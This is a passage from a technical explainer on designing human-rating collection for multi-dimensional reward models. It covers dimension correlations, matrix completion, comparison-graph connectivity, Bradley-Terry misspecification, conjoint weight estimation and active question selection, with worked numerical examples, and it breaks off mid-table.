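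If the overall reward is a weighted average of the dimensions, its mean over all outputs can be calculated from the column means without knowing the overlap. The overlap does affect how much the reward varies from output to output, and the result of any rule that requires an output to be good on several dimensions at once.

A reward model trained on single ratings can narrow the range if it predicts confidently. Suppose it correctly predicts from the text that half of the outputs each have a 90% chance of being accurate and a 90% chance of being tactful, while the other half have a 10% chance of each. The share of outputs that are both accurate and tactful is then between 80% and 90% in the first half and between 0% and 10% in the second, or between 40% and 50% overall. The range would be 0% to 50% without the text, or if the model predicted 50% for both qualities on every output.

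Rating both dimensions on a sample of outputs directly measures how the two dimensions are related. With 100 outputs, the standard error of the share that is good on both is at most five percentage points. In the running example, rating them takes 100 × 120 seconds, or 3.3 of the 100 hours. Having different people rate the two dimensions keeps one rater's halo effect from inflating the correlation, but two people must then read each output.

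With five dimensions, the collector needs all ten pairs. Correlations with a third dimension are a poor substitute for a pair that is missing. If accuracy and clarity have correlation a, and clarity and tone have correlation b, the correlation between accuracy and tone can be anything in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

When a and b are both 0.8, the third correlation can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. When both are 0.5, it can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1, so even its sign is unknown. Spending the whole budget on balanced pairs gives 3,000 outputs, 300 for each pair, which is enough to estimate a correlation near zero with a standard error of about 0.06.

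Rating dimensions in pairs doesn't determine the full joint distribution either. Suppose three dimensions are each good half the time and every pair is independent. The share of outputs that are good on all three could be anywhere from 0% to 25%. It is 0% if the third dimension is good exactly when the other two differ, and 25% if it is good exactly when they match. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the means, variances and pairwise correlations are enough, but scores from 0 to 4 are at best roughly normal. A developer who intends to accept only outputs that are good on every dimension should get at least some outputs rated on all of them.

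### Filling rows from a few hidden factors

Once the correlations are known, an output's ratings on some dimensions help predict its ratings on the others. A linear prediction from one rating removes a share of the variance equal to the square of the correlation. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so predicting correctness from helpfulness removes 88% of the variance. Verbosity had a correlation of 0.06 with helpfulness, so the same method removes less than 1%.

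Predicted ratings vary less than real ones, so an analyst who treats them as real will underestimate the variation between outputs and be too confident in any conclusion. A common remedy in surveys is multiple imputation, in which the analyst fills the missing cells several times with random draws from the range of plausible scores and repeats the analysis on each version of the table.

Low rank is a stronger assumption than correlation. A table has rank r if every score is a combination of r hidden factors. With r = 2, the factors might be substance and style, with accuracy depending mostly on substance and tone mostly on style. Each output has a value for each factor, and each dimension has two weights that convert those values into a score.

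An n by k table of rank r therefore needs nr numbers for the outputs and kr for the dimensions. However, r² of these are redundant, because any invertible mixing of the factors can be undone in the conversion without changing a single score. The number of free parameters is

nr + kr − r² = r(n + k − r)

Completing a rank-2 table of 1,000 outputs rated on five dimensions requires at least 2 × 1,003 = 2,006 of its 5,000 ratings, unless there is an additional source of information. This minimum applies even if raters never make a mistake.

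Those ratings must also be in the right places. Each output has two unknowns of its own, so every row needs at least two ratings. Output 3 in the earlier table had only a tone score of 4, which may be a good sign for its style but leaves its substance unknown. One rating per output isn't enough to fill a table of rank 2, however many outputs there are, unless a model predicts the missing ratings from the outputs' text.

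Exactly two ratings in every row aren't enough either. Whatever the conversion numbers are, some pair of factor values will fit two ratings perfectly, so the ratings provide no information about the conversion. Some rows therefore need a third rating, which is why the count is 2,006 and not 2,000. A collector with only two ratings per row can get around this by assuming that the factor values follow a common distribution, such as the normal distribution Zhang and colleagues assume in one of their models. The correlations between dimensions then determine the predictions, as in the helpfulness example.

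Computers cannot generally search directly for the table of lowest rank that fits the ratings. The usual substitute uses singular values, which measure how much each hidden factor contributes to a table. A table of rank r has exactly r singular values above zero, and their sum is the nuclear norm. The method looks for a complete table Z that minimises

½ Σ (score_ij − Z_ij)² + λ × (nuclear norm of Z)

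where the first sum covers the filled cells only, and λ sets how strongly the method favours tables with few factors.

Zhang and colleagues cite proofs from 2011 and 2012 that this works with high probability if the number of ratings is on the order of n times a power of log n. Recovery is exact if the ratings contain no noise and approximate otherwise. The proofs assume that the filled cells are chosen at random, which active selection and skipped questions both violate. They also require a condition such as incoherence, which means that the table's information is spread over many rows and columns. For example, a table of zeros with a single 4 has rank 1, but the only way to find the 4 is to ask about that cell.

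The guarantee is nearly useless for a rubric with five dimensions. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, and 7 × 1,000 is already more than the table's 5,000 cells. So many ratings are needed because random selection leaves some rows with too few. If each cell in a five-column table has a 50% chance of being filled, about 19% of rows will have fewer than two ratings and cannot be completed at rank 2. The collector has to fill about 90% of the cells to expect fewer than one such row in 1,000.

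A fixed design avoids these unlucky rows. With three ratings in every row, the collector needs 3,000 ratings instead of 5,000, or 40% fewer. But rating three dimensions takes 135 seconds per output and rating five takes 165, so rater time falls by only 18%. The collector also has to trust that two factors explain everything and accept errors in the filled cells. The potential saving is much larger with 100 columns, because a table of rank 2 then has 100,000 cells but only 2,196 free parameters. Matrix completion became popular for predicting people's ratings across thousands of films or products, where most of the table is always empty, but few rubrics have that many columns.

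### Comparisons that don't connect

Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, which stay the same if a constant is added to every reward. If raters compare outputs 1, 2 and 3 with each other, and outputs 4 and 5 with each other, but never compare outputs from different groups, a different constant can be added to each group's rewards. The comparisons therefore can't show whether output 4 is better than output 1.

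The comparisons form a graph in which each output is a point and a line joins any two outputs that raters have compared. Within each connected part of this graph, the comparisons determine the rewards up to one constant. A single comparison between output 1 and output 4 would join the parts, but the result would be very uncertain. The estimate can also fail in a connected graph. If output 1 wins all ten of its comparisons, a larger reward for output 1 always fits better, so the likelihood has no maximum. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore assume a known limit on the size of the rewards and show that the worst-case error is infinite without one.

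A dataset with two outputs for each prompt is as disconnected as possible, so every prompt can have its own hidden offset. A reward model connects the prompts by using the same parameters for all of them. In the linear case that Liu and colleagues describe, the difference in rewards is a weighted sum of the differences in the outputs' features. A feature that is always the same for both outputs, such as the language of the prompt, drops out of every difference, so no number of comparisons can determine its weight.

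The shape of a connected graph also affects the error. Suppose a collector can make 240 comparisons among 16 outputs. If the outputs are about equally good, each comparison has a Fisher information of 0.25, so m comparisons of one pair give their difference a variance of about 4/m. Variances add along a chain of comparisons, and parallel routes between two outputs reduce the variance of their difference, as with electrical resistance. The table shows the resulting standard error for the two outputs whose difference is least certain.

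| Design | Pairs compared | Comparisons per pair | Standard error, worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 120 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Star: one output against each of the others | 15 | 16 | 0.71 |
| Cycle | 16 | 15 | 1.03 |
| Barbell: two complete groups of eight with one link | 57 | about 4 | 1.19 |
| Chain | 15 | 16 | 1.94 |

An error of 0.50 would turn an even match into a predicted 62% win, and an error of 1.94 would turn it into a predicted 87% win. The star design does well with few pairs, but only if the central output is middling. If that output beats everything, all the comparisons are lopsided and provide little information.

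Shah and colleagues proved how the worst-case error grows with the number of outputs d and comparisons n. For the complete graph and the star, the total squared error over all outputs is proportional to d²/n, so doubling the number of outputs without adding comparisons multiplies the error by four. For the chain, the cycle and the barbell, the error grows at least as fast as d³/n, so the same doubling multiplies it by at least eight.

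Their upper bound on the error is proportional to d/(λ₂n), where λ₂ measures connectivity. For any list of rewards v, consider the sum

Σ (share of comparisons spent on pair j, k) × (v_j − v_k)²

over all pairs. λ₂ is the smallest value of this sum among lists that average zero and whose squares add up to 1. It is close to zero when the rewards could change substantially with hardly any effect on the differences that raters judge. In a barbell, for instance, one half could move up and the other down, and only the single link between them would register the change. In a disconnected graph, λ₂ is exactly zero.

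A collector doesn't need to compare every pair of outputs. With 2,000 outputs, there are about two million pairs. An expander, a sparse graph without bottlenecks, achieves the same d²/n rate by comparing each output with a handful of others. Pairing each output with several others at random usually produces an expander.

Shah and colleagues also tested five designs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each of three experiments, 140 people compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs or the distances between cities. The complete graph generally gave the lowest error and the chain the highest, as the theory predicts. They caution that real answers can differ from the assumed model, which may change which designs have the lowest error.

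The bad designs are bad only for some purposes. Shah and colleagues show that the error in predicting new comparisons between the same pairs, in the same proportions, is proportional to d/n whatever the design's shape. A chain is fine for predicting which of two neighbours wins, but it fails for comparing the outputs at its ends, which a developer needs to do when ranking many outputs and keeping the best.

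Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the idea to reward models that share parameters across prompts. They take two candidate reward functions and divide how much the functions differ on the pairs that raters compared by how much they differ on the outputs that matter at test time. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all candidates. If it is low, two reward functions can match on all the training comparisons and still give very different rewards at test time. For a fixed list of outputs with one reward each, the measure is equivalent to λ₂.

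They tested it by training simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and evaluating them on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself was right 82% of the time. The one trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity to the test set, reached 78%, and those trained on two safety-focused datasets with much lower connectivity reached 74% and 75%. This is consistent with the theory, but four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from other differences between them, and the test labels came from another reward model. Of the two safety datasets, the one with about four times the connectivity produced the slightly less accurate model. In their synthetic experiments, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

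### When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong

All these results assume that each output has a single reward and that differences between rewards explain raters' answers. This implies that odds multiply. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 each time, so A should beat C with odds of 49 to 9, or 84% of the time. Raters may not behave this way. They might judge A against B on accuracy, B against C on clarity, and C against A on brevity, and prefer C to A 70% of the time.

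Pukdee and colleagues show what training recovers in such cases. With enough data, it finds the rewards whose predicted win chances are closest to the true ones, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Each pair counts in proportion to how often the collector had it compared. The answer therefore depends on the choice of pairs as well as on people's preferences. With the three outputs above, where A really beats C 30% of the time, unlimited data would give:

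| Comparisons of A with C | Predicted chance that A beats C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | A |
| As many as for each other pair | 50% | All equal |
| Twice as many as for each other pair | 42% | C |

Two collectors could thus ask the same people about the same outputs and arrive at opposite rankings. Collecting more answers would not reveal the problem, because it would only make the wrong fit more precise. Pukdee and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic preferences altered to violate the Bradley-Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted win chances was 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for data that followed the model. The learned rewards were about equally close to the best-fitting ones in both cases.

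Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing outputs are drawn independently of each other. They note that the model may be wrong when a developer creates comparisons by editing a good answer into a bad one, or the reverse, because this breaks the independence. Testing for independence on real text is difficult. A collector can more easily pick some groups of three outputs, A, B and C, have raters compare all three pairs many times, and check whether the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C.

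The model can also be false when raters disagree, even if each rater follows it perfectly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B by a reward difference of 2, and 40% prefer B to A by a difference of 4. B's average reward is then higher by 0.4. But raters in the larger group pick A 88% of the time and those in the smaller group pick it 2% of the time, so A wins 54% of all comparisons. A single reward model trained on the pooled answers will rank A first, because a difference of 4 changes a rater's answers only slightly more than a difference of 2 does, and strong preferences therefore count for little more than weaker ones.

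Neither ranking is simply correct. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between raters can bias the reward model, but they call the choice of target an open problem. The target could be an average over everyone, a separate reward for each group or person, or a compromise that no group finds too bad. They also leave open when sparse, conflicting comparisons are enough to determine any of these targets.

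One popular model gives each rater a reliability β and replaces the difference in rewards with β times the difference. This allows for careless raters, but not for raters who want different things, unless β is negative. Doubling every β and halving every reward leaves the predictions the same, so the analyst has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average β to 1.

An analyst can represent different tastes in a table with a row for each rater, a column for each output and the rater's rewards in the cells. Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, point out that without further assumptions, one person's rewards are unrelated to anyone else's, so each person's have to be learned separately. They instead assume that the table has low rank, meaning that a few hidden factors explain everyone's tastes, and prove that comparisons are then enough to learn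 it. Their method uses a variant of the nuclear norm, and no other method could learn the table from substantially fewer comparisons in the worst case. It also works when some pairs can't sensibly be compared, such as a car and a watch. People who agree about cars may also agree about watches, so comparisons of cars can help predict a person's choice between two watches.

This table is more promising for matrix completion than a table of outputs and dimensions, because it can have hundreds of columns. But matrix completion only works here if the collector records who gave each answer and asks each person several questions. If every rater makes a single comparison and A wins half of them, the raters may all be indifferent, or half may firmly prefer A and the other half B. As with accuracy and tact, the collector needs two answers from the same row to tell these cases apart.

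## Learning how much each dimension counts

Suppose answer A scores 4 for accuracy and 1 for tone, while answer B scores 3 for both. A is more accurate and B has the better tone, but which one the rater prefers depends on how much weight they give each dimension. A reward model could predict every score perfectly and still rank these two answers wrongly if it used the wrong weights.

The simplest way to combine the scores is the additive form:

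reward = Σ w_j × s_j

where s_j is the output's score on dimension j and w_j is the weight of that dimension. The difference in reward between A and B is w_accuracy − 2 × w_tone, so A is better if accuracy counts more than twice as much as tone.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the score difference is 0.4 and raters choose A 60% of the time. If the weights are five times as large, they choose A 88% of the time. The ratios between the weights therefore reflect what raters care about, and the overall size of the weights reflects how consistently raters answer.

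### When dimensions interact

The additive form assumes that one more point for tone is always worth the same. Suppose instead that tone counts for nothing when an answer is dangerous, so that the true rewards are:

| | Cold | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 2 |
| Dangerous | 0 | 0 |

Warmth adds 1 to the reward in the first row and 0 in the second, so no single weight can represent both. The additive form that best fits these four rewards adds 0.5 for warmth in both rows, so it undervalues warmth in safe answers and ranks a warm dangerous answer above a cold dangerous one.

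A collector can add a column for safety multiplied by tone and give it its own weight. Five dimensions have ten such pairwise products, so including them all raises the number of weights from 5 to 15. If only one interaction matters, it is easier to reject dangerous answers with a separate rule and use the additive form for the rest.

### Inferring weights from choices

People seem to be bad at stating their own weights when raters are asked about many dimensions. In *A Comparison of Conjoint Methods When There Are Many Attributes*, Pullman, Dodson and Moore (1999) described national parks by 17 attributes and concluded that people apparently could not report accurately how much each one mattered to them.

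Market researchers instead use conjoint analysis, which infers weights from people's overall judgements of products. In the version closest to comparing outputs, respondents choose between products described by their attributes. The standard statistical model adds up the values of each product's attributes, and the probability of choosing a product depends on these totals. With two products, this is the Bradley-Terry model with an additive reward.

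Some researchers argue that people can handle only about four to seven attributes at once. In 1974, Paul Green proposed varying only a few at a time, which became known as a partial-profile design. *A comparison of partial profile designs for discrete choice experiments* (Kessels, Jones and Goos, 2012) describes one for JMP, a statistics program. Customers saw 15 pairs of graph displays and picked the one they preferred in each pair. The displays had seven attributes, such as background colour, but only three differed within a pair. The researchers used balanced blocks to choose which three, as in dimensional subsampling.

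The four-to-seven limit is disputed. Jordan Louviere, a choice researcher, points out that shoppers choose breakfast cereals from a crowded supermarket aisle without much trouble. But several other studies found that people's choices become noisier as attributes are added. Kessels and colleagues think a better reason to use partial profiles is that some people decide on one attribute alone. If a rater always picks the more accurate answer, only pairs of equally accurate answers provide information about the other weights, because they force the rater to weigh the remaining dimensions.

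Partial profiles can also require more answers. When choices are close to even, each one provides Fisher information of 0.25 × d_j² about weight j, where d_j is the difference between the two options on attribute j. If three of seven attributes vary at a time, each weight gets information from only three-sevenths of the questions, so the survey needs 2.3 times as many answers to reach the same precision, unless the simpler questions reduce the standard deviation of the noise by about 35%.

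Pullman and colleagues found no sign that full profiles overwhelmed people, even with 17 attributes. They randomly assigned people to one of four methods and tested how well each method predicted later choices. Full profiles consistently did best, followed by full profiles limited to the eight attributes that each person called most important. The other two methods, which were designed for long lists of attributes, did worse on most measures. None of the four was a balanced partial-profile design like JMP's. Also, a list of 17 facts about a park is much quicker to read than two long outputs.

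### What raters assume about hidden attributes

Many partial-profile surveys leave out the attributes that don't vary. This only works if respondents treat the hidden attributes as equal, and if those attributes don't change the value of the visible ones. JMP's customers could see all seven attributes because a graph can't be shown without attributes such as background colour.

The same problem would arise if a collector described outputs by their scores instead of showing the text. Asking a rater to choose between "accuracy 4, tone 1" and "accuracy 3, tone 3" would save 180 seconds of reading per comparison in the running example. But a rater might assume that the more accurate answer is also more complete. If the rater expects b extra points of completeness for each point of accuracy, the analyst will estimate accuracy's weight as

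w_accuracy + b × w_completeness

With weights of 0.5 and 0.4 and b = 0.5, the estimate is 0.7. Showing the completeness scores and making them equal should remove most of this error.

With real text, the rater sees every dimension of an answer, so the collector has to find or write pairs of answers that match on some dimensions. This is difficult because rewriting an answer to make it warmer may also make it longer or less clear.

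### Fewer questions per person

Estimating each person's weights separately by least squares requires more answers from them than there are attributes. *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* (Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues, 1996) avoids this requirement by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. Each person's estimate is then a compromise between their own answers and the group average.

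For example, suppose the weight of tone averages 0.3 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.2. One person's few answers give an estimate of 0.7, with a standard error of 0.3. That estimate gets a share of 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.31, and the group average gets the rest, so the combined estimate is 0.42. With more answers from this person, the combined estimate would move closer to the one based on their answers alone.

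Lenk and colleagues tested the method by randomly deleting answers from complete sets. They could still estimate each person's weights when too few answers remained for least squares. This supports asking each person fewer questions, but it doesn't support hiding attributes, because each remaining question still showed a full profile. Random deletion is also an easier test than real dropout, since people who give up early may differ from those who finish.

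Their analysis also covers how to divide a fixed budget when everyone sees the same profiles. The more people's weights differ relative to the noise in their answers, the better it is to ask more people fewer questions each. They assumed that answers don't get worse in long questionnaires. If answers do get worse, short questionnaires are even more useful.

### AMPLe: halving the possible weights

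*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2025) introduces AMPLe, which uses comparisons to find one person's weights. The method assumes an additive reward, nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and known scores for every output on every dimension.

AMPLe starts by treating all possible weights as equally likely. It then repeats three steps:

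1. Choose the pair of outputs for which the predicted chance of either answer is closest to 50%.
2. Ask the person which output is better.
3. Multiply the probability of all weights that agree with the answer by 1 − γ and the probability of all others by γ, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

Here γ is a number between 0 and 0.5 that allows for mistakes. The estimate is whichever set of weights has the highest probability, with ties broken at random.

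Suppose there are two dimensions, accuracy with weight w and tone with weight 1 − w, and γ is 0.2. In the first pair, one output is a point more accurate and the other is a point warmer, so the answer depends on whether w is above 0.5. If the person picks the accurate output, the probability that w is above 0.5 rises from 50% to 80%.

The next even split is at w = 0.69, which corresponds to one point of accuracy against 2.2 points of tone. If the person now picks the warmer output, the probabilities are:

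| Weight of accuracy | At the start | After one answer | After two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 32% |
| 0.5 to 0.69 | 19% | 30% | 48% |
| Above 0.69 | 31% | 50% | 20% |

After two answers, nearly half the probability lies in less than a fifth of the range. If the first answer was a mistake, later answers can correct it, because weights below 0.5 still have a 32% probability.

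The usual Bayesian update would use the Bradley-Terry probabilities in the third step. Oh and colleagues prove that this update can converge to the wrong weights when the pairs are random. In their counterexample, the person never makes a mistake but the model assigns mistakes a high probability, so answers to easy comparisons keep pushing the weights towards an extreme. Estimating the person's reliability along with the weights would avoid this particular failure. The proof that AMPLe converges requires γ to be larger than the person's highest error rate on any pair.

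Oh and colleagues tested AMPLe on simulated users. The table gives results for summaries with three dimensions, where about 23% of the simulated answers were wrong. It shows how often using the estimated weights instead of the true ones changed which output scored higher.

| Update | Selection | 10 comparisons | 20 comparisons | 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMPLe's | Active | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
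| AMPLe's | Random | 21.8% | 11.6% | 8.3% |
| Standard | Active | 24.3% | 25.7% | 6.4% |
| Standard | Random | 14.1% | 13.2% | 12.4% |

With the standard update, active selection was considerably worse than random selection for the first 20 comparisons. Early on, choosing informative questions helped only when combined with a good method for interpreting the answers. The differences were smaller on a chatbot task with fewer wrong answers, where AMPLe's error after 20 comparisons was 3.5% and the other three methods had errors between 5.3% and 6.1%.

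Twenty comparisons would take a rater 65 minutes in the running example, or about 1% of the budget. The weights take little time to learn because there are so few of them. But the simulated users had fixed weights and judged outputs by the same scores that AMPLe used. Real scores contain errors, which generally make a dimension look less important than it is. If a third of the variance in tone scores is noise and tone is unrelated to the other dimensions, a linear fit will underestimate tone's weight by a third.

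Other methods learn the dimensions as well as the weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) learns a set of shared dimensions from many users' comparisons, so a new user only has to answer enough questions to set the weights. Its experiments relied heavily on language models simulating users, because few datasets have several people judging the same pair. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) takes a similar approach, by default using 30 examples to adapt to each new simulated user.

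### Asking which dimensions mattered

Raters can also say why they chose an output. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred overall, which was better on each feature, and which features affected their choice. The feature comparisons show which colour or shape is better, while the overall choice and the explanation show how much colour and shape count.

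Peng and colleagues assumed that any feature a person didn't mention was irrelevant to that choice. They could then swap the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and keep the same winner. If the mushrooms differ on six features and the person mentions two, swapping every combination of the other four produces 15 extra comparisons. Training on them pushes the weights of the unmentioned features towards zero. However, the extra comparisons all depend on one remark, and a feature that matters slightly but that the person never mentions will get too little weight.

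In simulations, this method needed fewer examples than overall comparisons alone to learn an accurate reward, especially when only one or three of the six features mattered. A study with 36 people gave similar results. The 12 people who answered all three kinds of question didn't take significantly longer than those who only made overall comparisons, but with such small groups the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers told participants which reward function to use, so the study tested whether people can explain a preference they are given and didn't test whether they know their own.

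Swapping features is easy with mushrooms but difficult with text, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Later work on language models has used AI to supply some of the missing information. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses a language model to guess which feature lay behind a person's choice. The guess takes no rater time, but it may be wrong. *FaST* (2025) uses a language model to find relevant features and score outputs on them, then learns a reward model from each user's limited comparisons.

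In robotics, *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) used questions about single features to learn when each one matters. For example, a robot's distance from a stove is irrelevant when the stove is off. People saw two situations and chose the one in which the robot better respected a given feature, or answered "equal". In simulations, after 100 initial questions for each method, this method needed a tenth as many overall comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. The 12 people in a user study were able to answer such questions, and they disagreed about how context should matter.

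### Weights that depend on the prompt

The importance of a dimension can also vary between prompts. Safety matters a great deal for a question about explosives but hardly at all for one about algebra. ArmoRM, the reward model trained on 19 incompletely rated dimensions, therefore sets its weights separately for each prompt. A small neural network, called a gating network, takes the language model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs 19 weights that add up to 1. Wang and colleagues trained this network on overall comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, keeping the predicted dimension scores fixed.

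Because the weights can't be negative and most of the predicted scores rose with length, any combination of the scores would have favoured long answers. Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each dimension, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. This also removes credit for useful length, such as the extra sentences that make an answer complete.

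The gate handles some interactions, but not the one in the table of safe and dangerous answers. Its only input is the prompt, so two answers to the same prompt always get the same weights. It can weight safety so heavily that tone rarely decides the outcome, but if two answers are equally dangerous, the warmer one will still score higher.

A flexible gate needs far more data than a fixed set of weights. ArmoRM's gate has roughly six million parameters and was trained on about a million comparisons. Wang and colleagues report no benchmark result for ArmoRM with fixed weights, so it is unclear how much the gate improved the model.

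### Training on comparisons and scores together

ArmoRM's developers trained the dimension scores first and the weights afterwards. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* instead trains one language model with two final layers at the same time, one that outputs an overall reward and learns from comparisons, and another that outputs the dimension scores and learns from ratings. The total loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus the squared error of the dimension scores, each averaged over its own dataset. The two datasets don't need to contain the same outputs, so a collector can combine a large set of cheap comparisons with a small set of detailed ratings. No explicit weights connect the two layers, which influence each other only through the shared language model.

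Both layers improved. In one experiment with 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2's ratings, the dimension layer's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 66.0% to 79.9%. In the other three experiments, it gained between 4.4 and 13.0 points. With a smaller base model, the overall layer gained 4.6 points in one experiment and 6.8 in another.

These results may not contradict the finding by Xu and colleagues that overall scores are rarely worth collecting for someone who wants to know every dimension. RewardBench tests which of two outputs is better overall, and the dimension layer chose between them using the plain average of its predicted scores. Joint training could make that average more accurate by pulling every predicted score towards overall quality, much like a halo effect. Comparing the predictions with human ratings on each dimension would show whether this happened.

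The researchers also added a gate like ArmoRM's to an eight-billion-parameter version. This version matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4% on RewardBench's four main categories with far less training data, although it started from a newer language model.

### Extracting dimensions from overall comparisons

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, tried to do without dimension ratings. For each of 550,000 comparisons, they subtracted a language model's internal representation of the losing output from that of the winning output. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most, and treated each as a separate reward. A small set of comparisons from a new user determines how much weight each direction gets.

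Some directions matched recognisable qualities. With a small base model, the best of the top 100 directions picked the more humorous output 96% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward trained on the same comparisons. With a larger base model, the figures were 95% and 89%. Luo and colleagues picked the best direction using the test data, which contained as few as about 80 examples per quality, so the exact figures are probably too high. The match with humour is still real, because the best of 100 random directions picked this way would reach only about 65% by luck.

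Despite the name, these directions don't come from people's preferences. The method would find the same directions if every rater had chosen the opposite output. That would reverse the sign of every difference, but principal component analysis depends only on products of two differences, in which the signs cancel. Preferences affect the method later, through the new user's comparisons, and earlier if the language model was already a reward model, as two of the three in the study were.

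The directions must also be at right angles to each other, whereas the qualities that people care about often overlap. In the small model, the same direction best matched both humour and user-friendliness. A collector who needs to weight those two qualities differently would still have to ask people about each one.

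## Choosing which dimension to ask about next

With active selection, the collector uses raters' earlier answers to choose the next question. For example, once nearly every output has scored 4 for coherence, the collector asks about coherence less often. Random draws and balanced blocks spread questions across the table regardless of earlier answers.

Each question fills one cell of the table, so the collector has to choose an output and a dimension together. With 2,000 outputs and five dimensions, there are 10,000 possible first questions.

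The same choice arises in multi-label learning, where a model predicts which of several labels apply to an item, such as which bird species sing in a recording. *Active Learning in Incomplete Label Multiple Instance Multiple Label Learning* (Nguyen and Raich, 2021) describes three ways of asking. A collector can pick an item and have a person check every label, pick an item and a label together, or pick an item and then one of its labels. Checking every label is partly redundant because some labels predict others. *Multi-Label Active Learning from Crowds* (2015) introduces a method that picks an item, then the label with the least certain prediction, and then the person likely to judge that label most reliably.

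The joint choice leaves the most freedom, but it can take a lot of the rater's time if each question means reading another output. Nguyen and Raich make a similar point about recordings. A person can listen once and check for a few species, but may have to listen repeatedly to check for a long list. In the running example, two answers take 210 seconds if they are about different outputs and 120 if they are about the same one. A collector with a short rubric should therefore pick an output and then choose two or three dimensions to ask about while the rater has it open.

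### Uncertainty, information and relevance

The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling, which means asking about the cell whose score is hardest to predict. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, give entropy as a common measure of this. For a yes/no question with a predicted chance p of a yes, entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

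which equals 1 bit when p is 50% and 0.47 bits when p is 90%.

A collector can instead ask the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about everything else. One version, expected error reduction, retrains the model once for each possible answer to each candidate question, then picks the question with the lowest expected error. With 10,000 empty cells and five possible scores, choosing one question would take 50,000 training runs, so practical methods replace the retraining with a formula.

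Selection by relevance means asking only about the dimensions that matter for the prompt. It requires no earlier answers.

Uncertainty sampling can waste questions on a noisy dimension. Suppose half of the outputs are good and half are bad, and the model can't yet tell which are which. Raters call 90% of the good outputs accurate but only 30% of the bad ones. Asked whether an output is funny, they split evenly whatever its quality. The predicted chance of a yes is 60% for accuracy and 50% for humour:

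| | Entropy of the answer | Entropy if quality were known | Information about quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate? | 0.97 bits | 0.67 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Funny? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Uncertainty sampling picks the humour question, although the answer gives no information about quality. The humour question will be just as uncertain for each new output, so at one question per reading, the collector would go through all 2,000 outputs, using 58 of the 100 hours, before asking about accuracy. The funniness question in the image study by Collins and colleagues was nearly as uninformative.

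Subtracting the noise, as in the last column, solves this problem. But a rule can still choose badly if it is based only on what an answer reveals about its own cell. Zhang and colleagues call uncertainty sampling myopic because it doesn't account for the effect of an answer on the rest of the model. Even if accuracy and brevity are equally uncertain, asking about accuracy may be more useful, because an accuracy score also helps to predict completeness and a brevity score may predict nothing else.

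It may be easier to remove a dimension that raters can't apply consistently before collection starts. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), a method for assembling rubrics, uses labels from several AI judges and a small set of human labels to estimate whether competent graders can apply each criterion consistently. A judge counts as a vote against a criterion if its label differs from the majority of the other judges on any output. Human raters could take the judges' place in a pilot, with a more forgiving threshold.

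### Active Matrix Factorization

Zhang and colleagues developed Active Matrix Factorization to shorten questionnaires. Their table has a row for each respondent and a column for each question. To apply the method to reward models, a collector would replace respondents with outputs and questions with dimensions.

The method assumes low rank, meaning that a few hidden factors explain most of the scores. Output i has a list of factor values u_i, dimension j has a list of weights v_j, and the score is their dot product plus normally distributed noise with variance 1/α. A best estimate μ and a precision matrix Λ describe what the collector knows about u_i. Λ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, so higher precision means less uncertainty.

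The procedure for one output is:

1. Take the dimension weights from a table that people have already filled in, and set μ and Λ to the average and the inverse covariance of the factor values in that table.
2. For each dimension that nobody has scored yet, calculate what the precision would become after a score: Λ_new = Λ + α v_j v_jᵀ.
3. Invert each new matrix and add up its diagonal entries. This sum, the trace, is the total remaining variance of the hidden factors.
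4. Ask about the dimension with the smallest trace.
5. Update the estimate to μ_new = Λ_new⁻¹ (Λμ + α × score × v_j) and return to step 2.

For example, suppose the two hidden factors are again substance and style. They are uncorrelated and each starts with a variance of 1, so the trace starts at 2. The noise variance is also 1.

| Dimension | Weights on substance and style | Trace if asked first | Trace if asked after accuracy |
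|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (1, 0) | 1.50 | |
| Completeness | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.55 | 1.35 |
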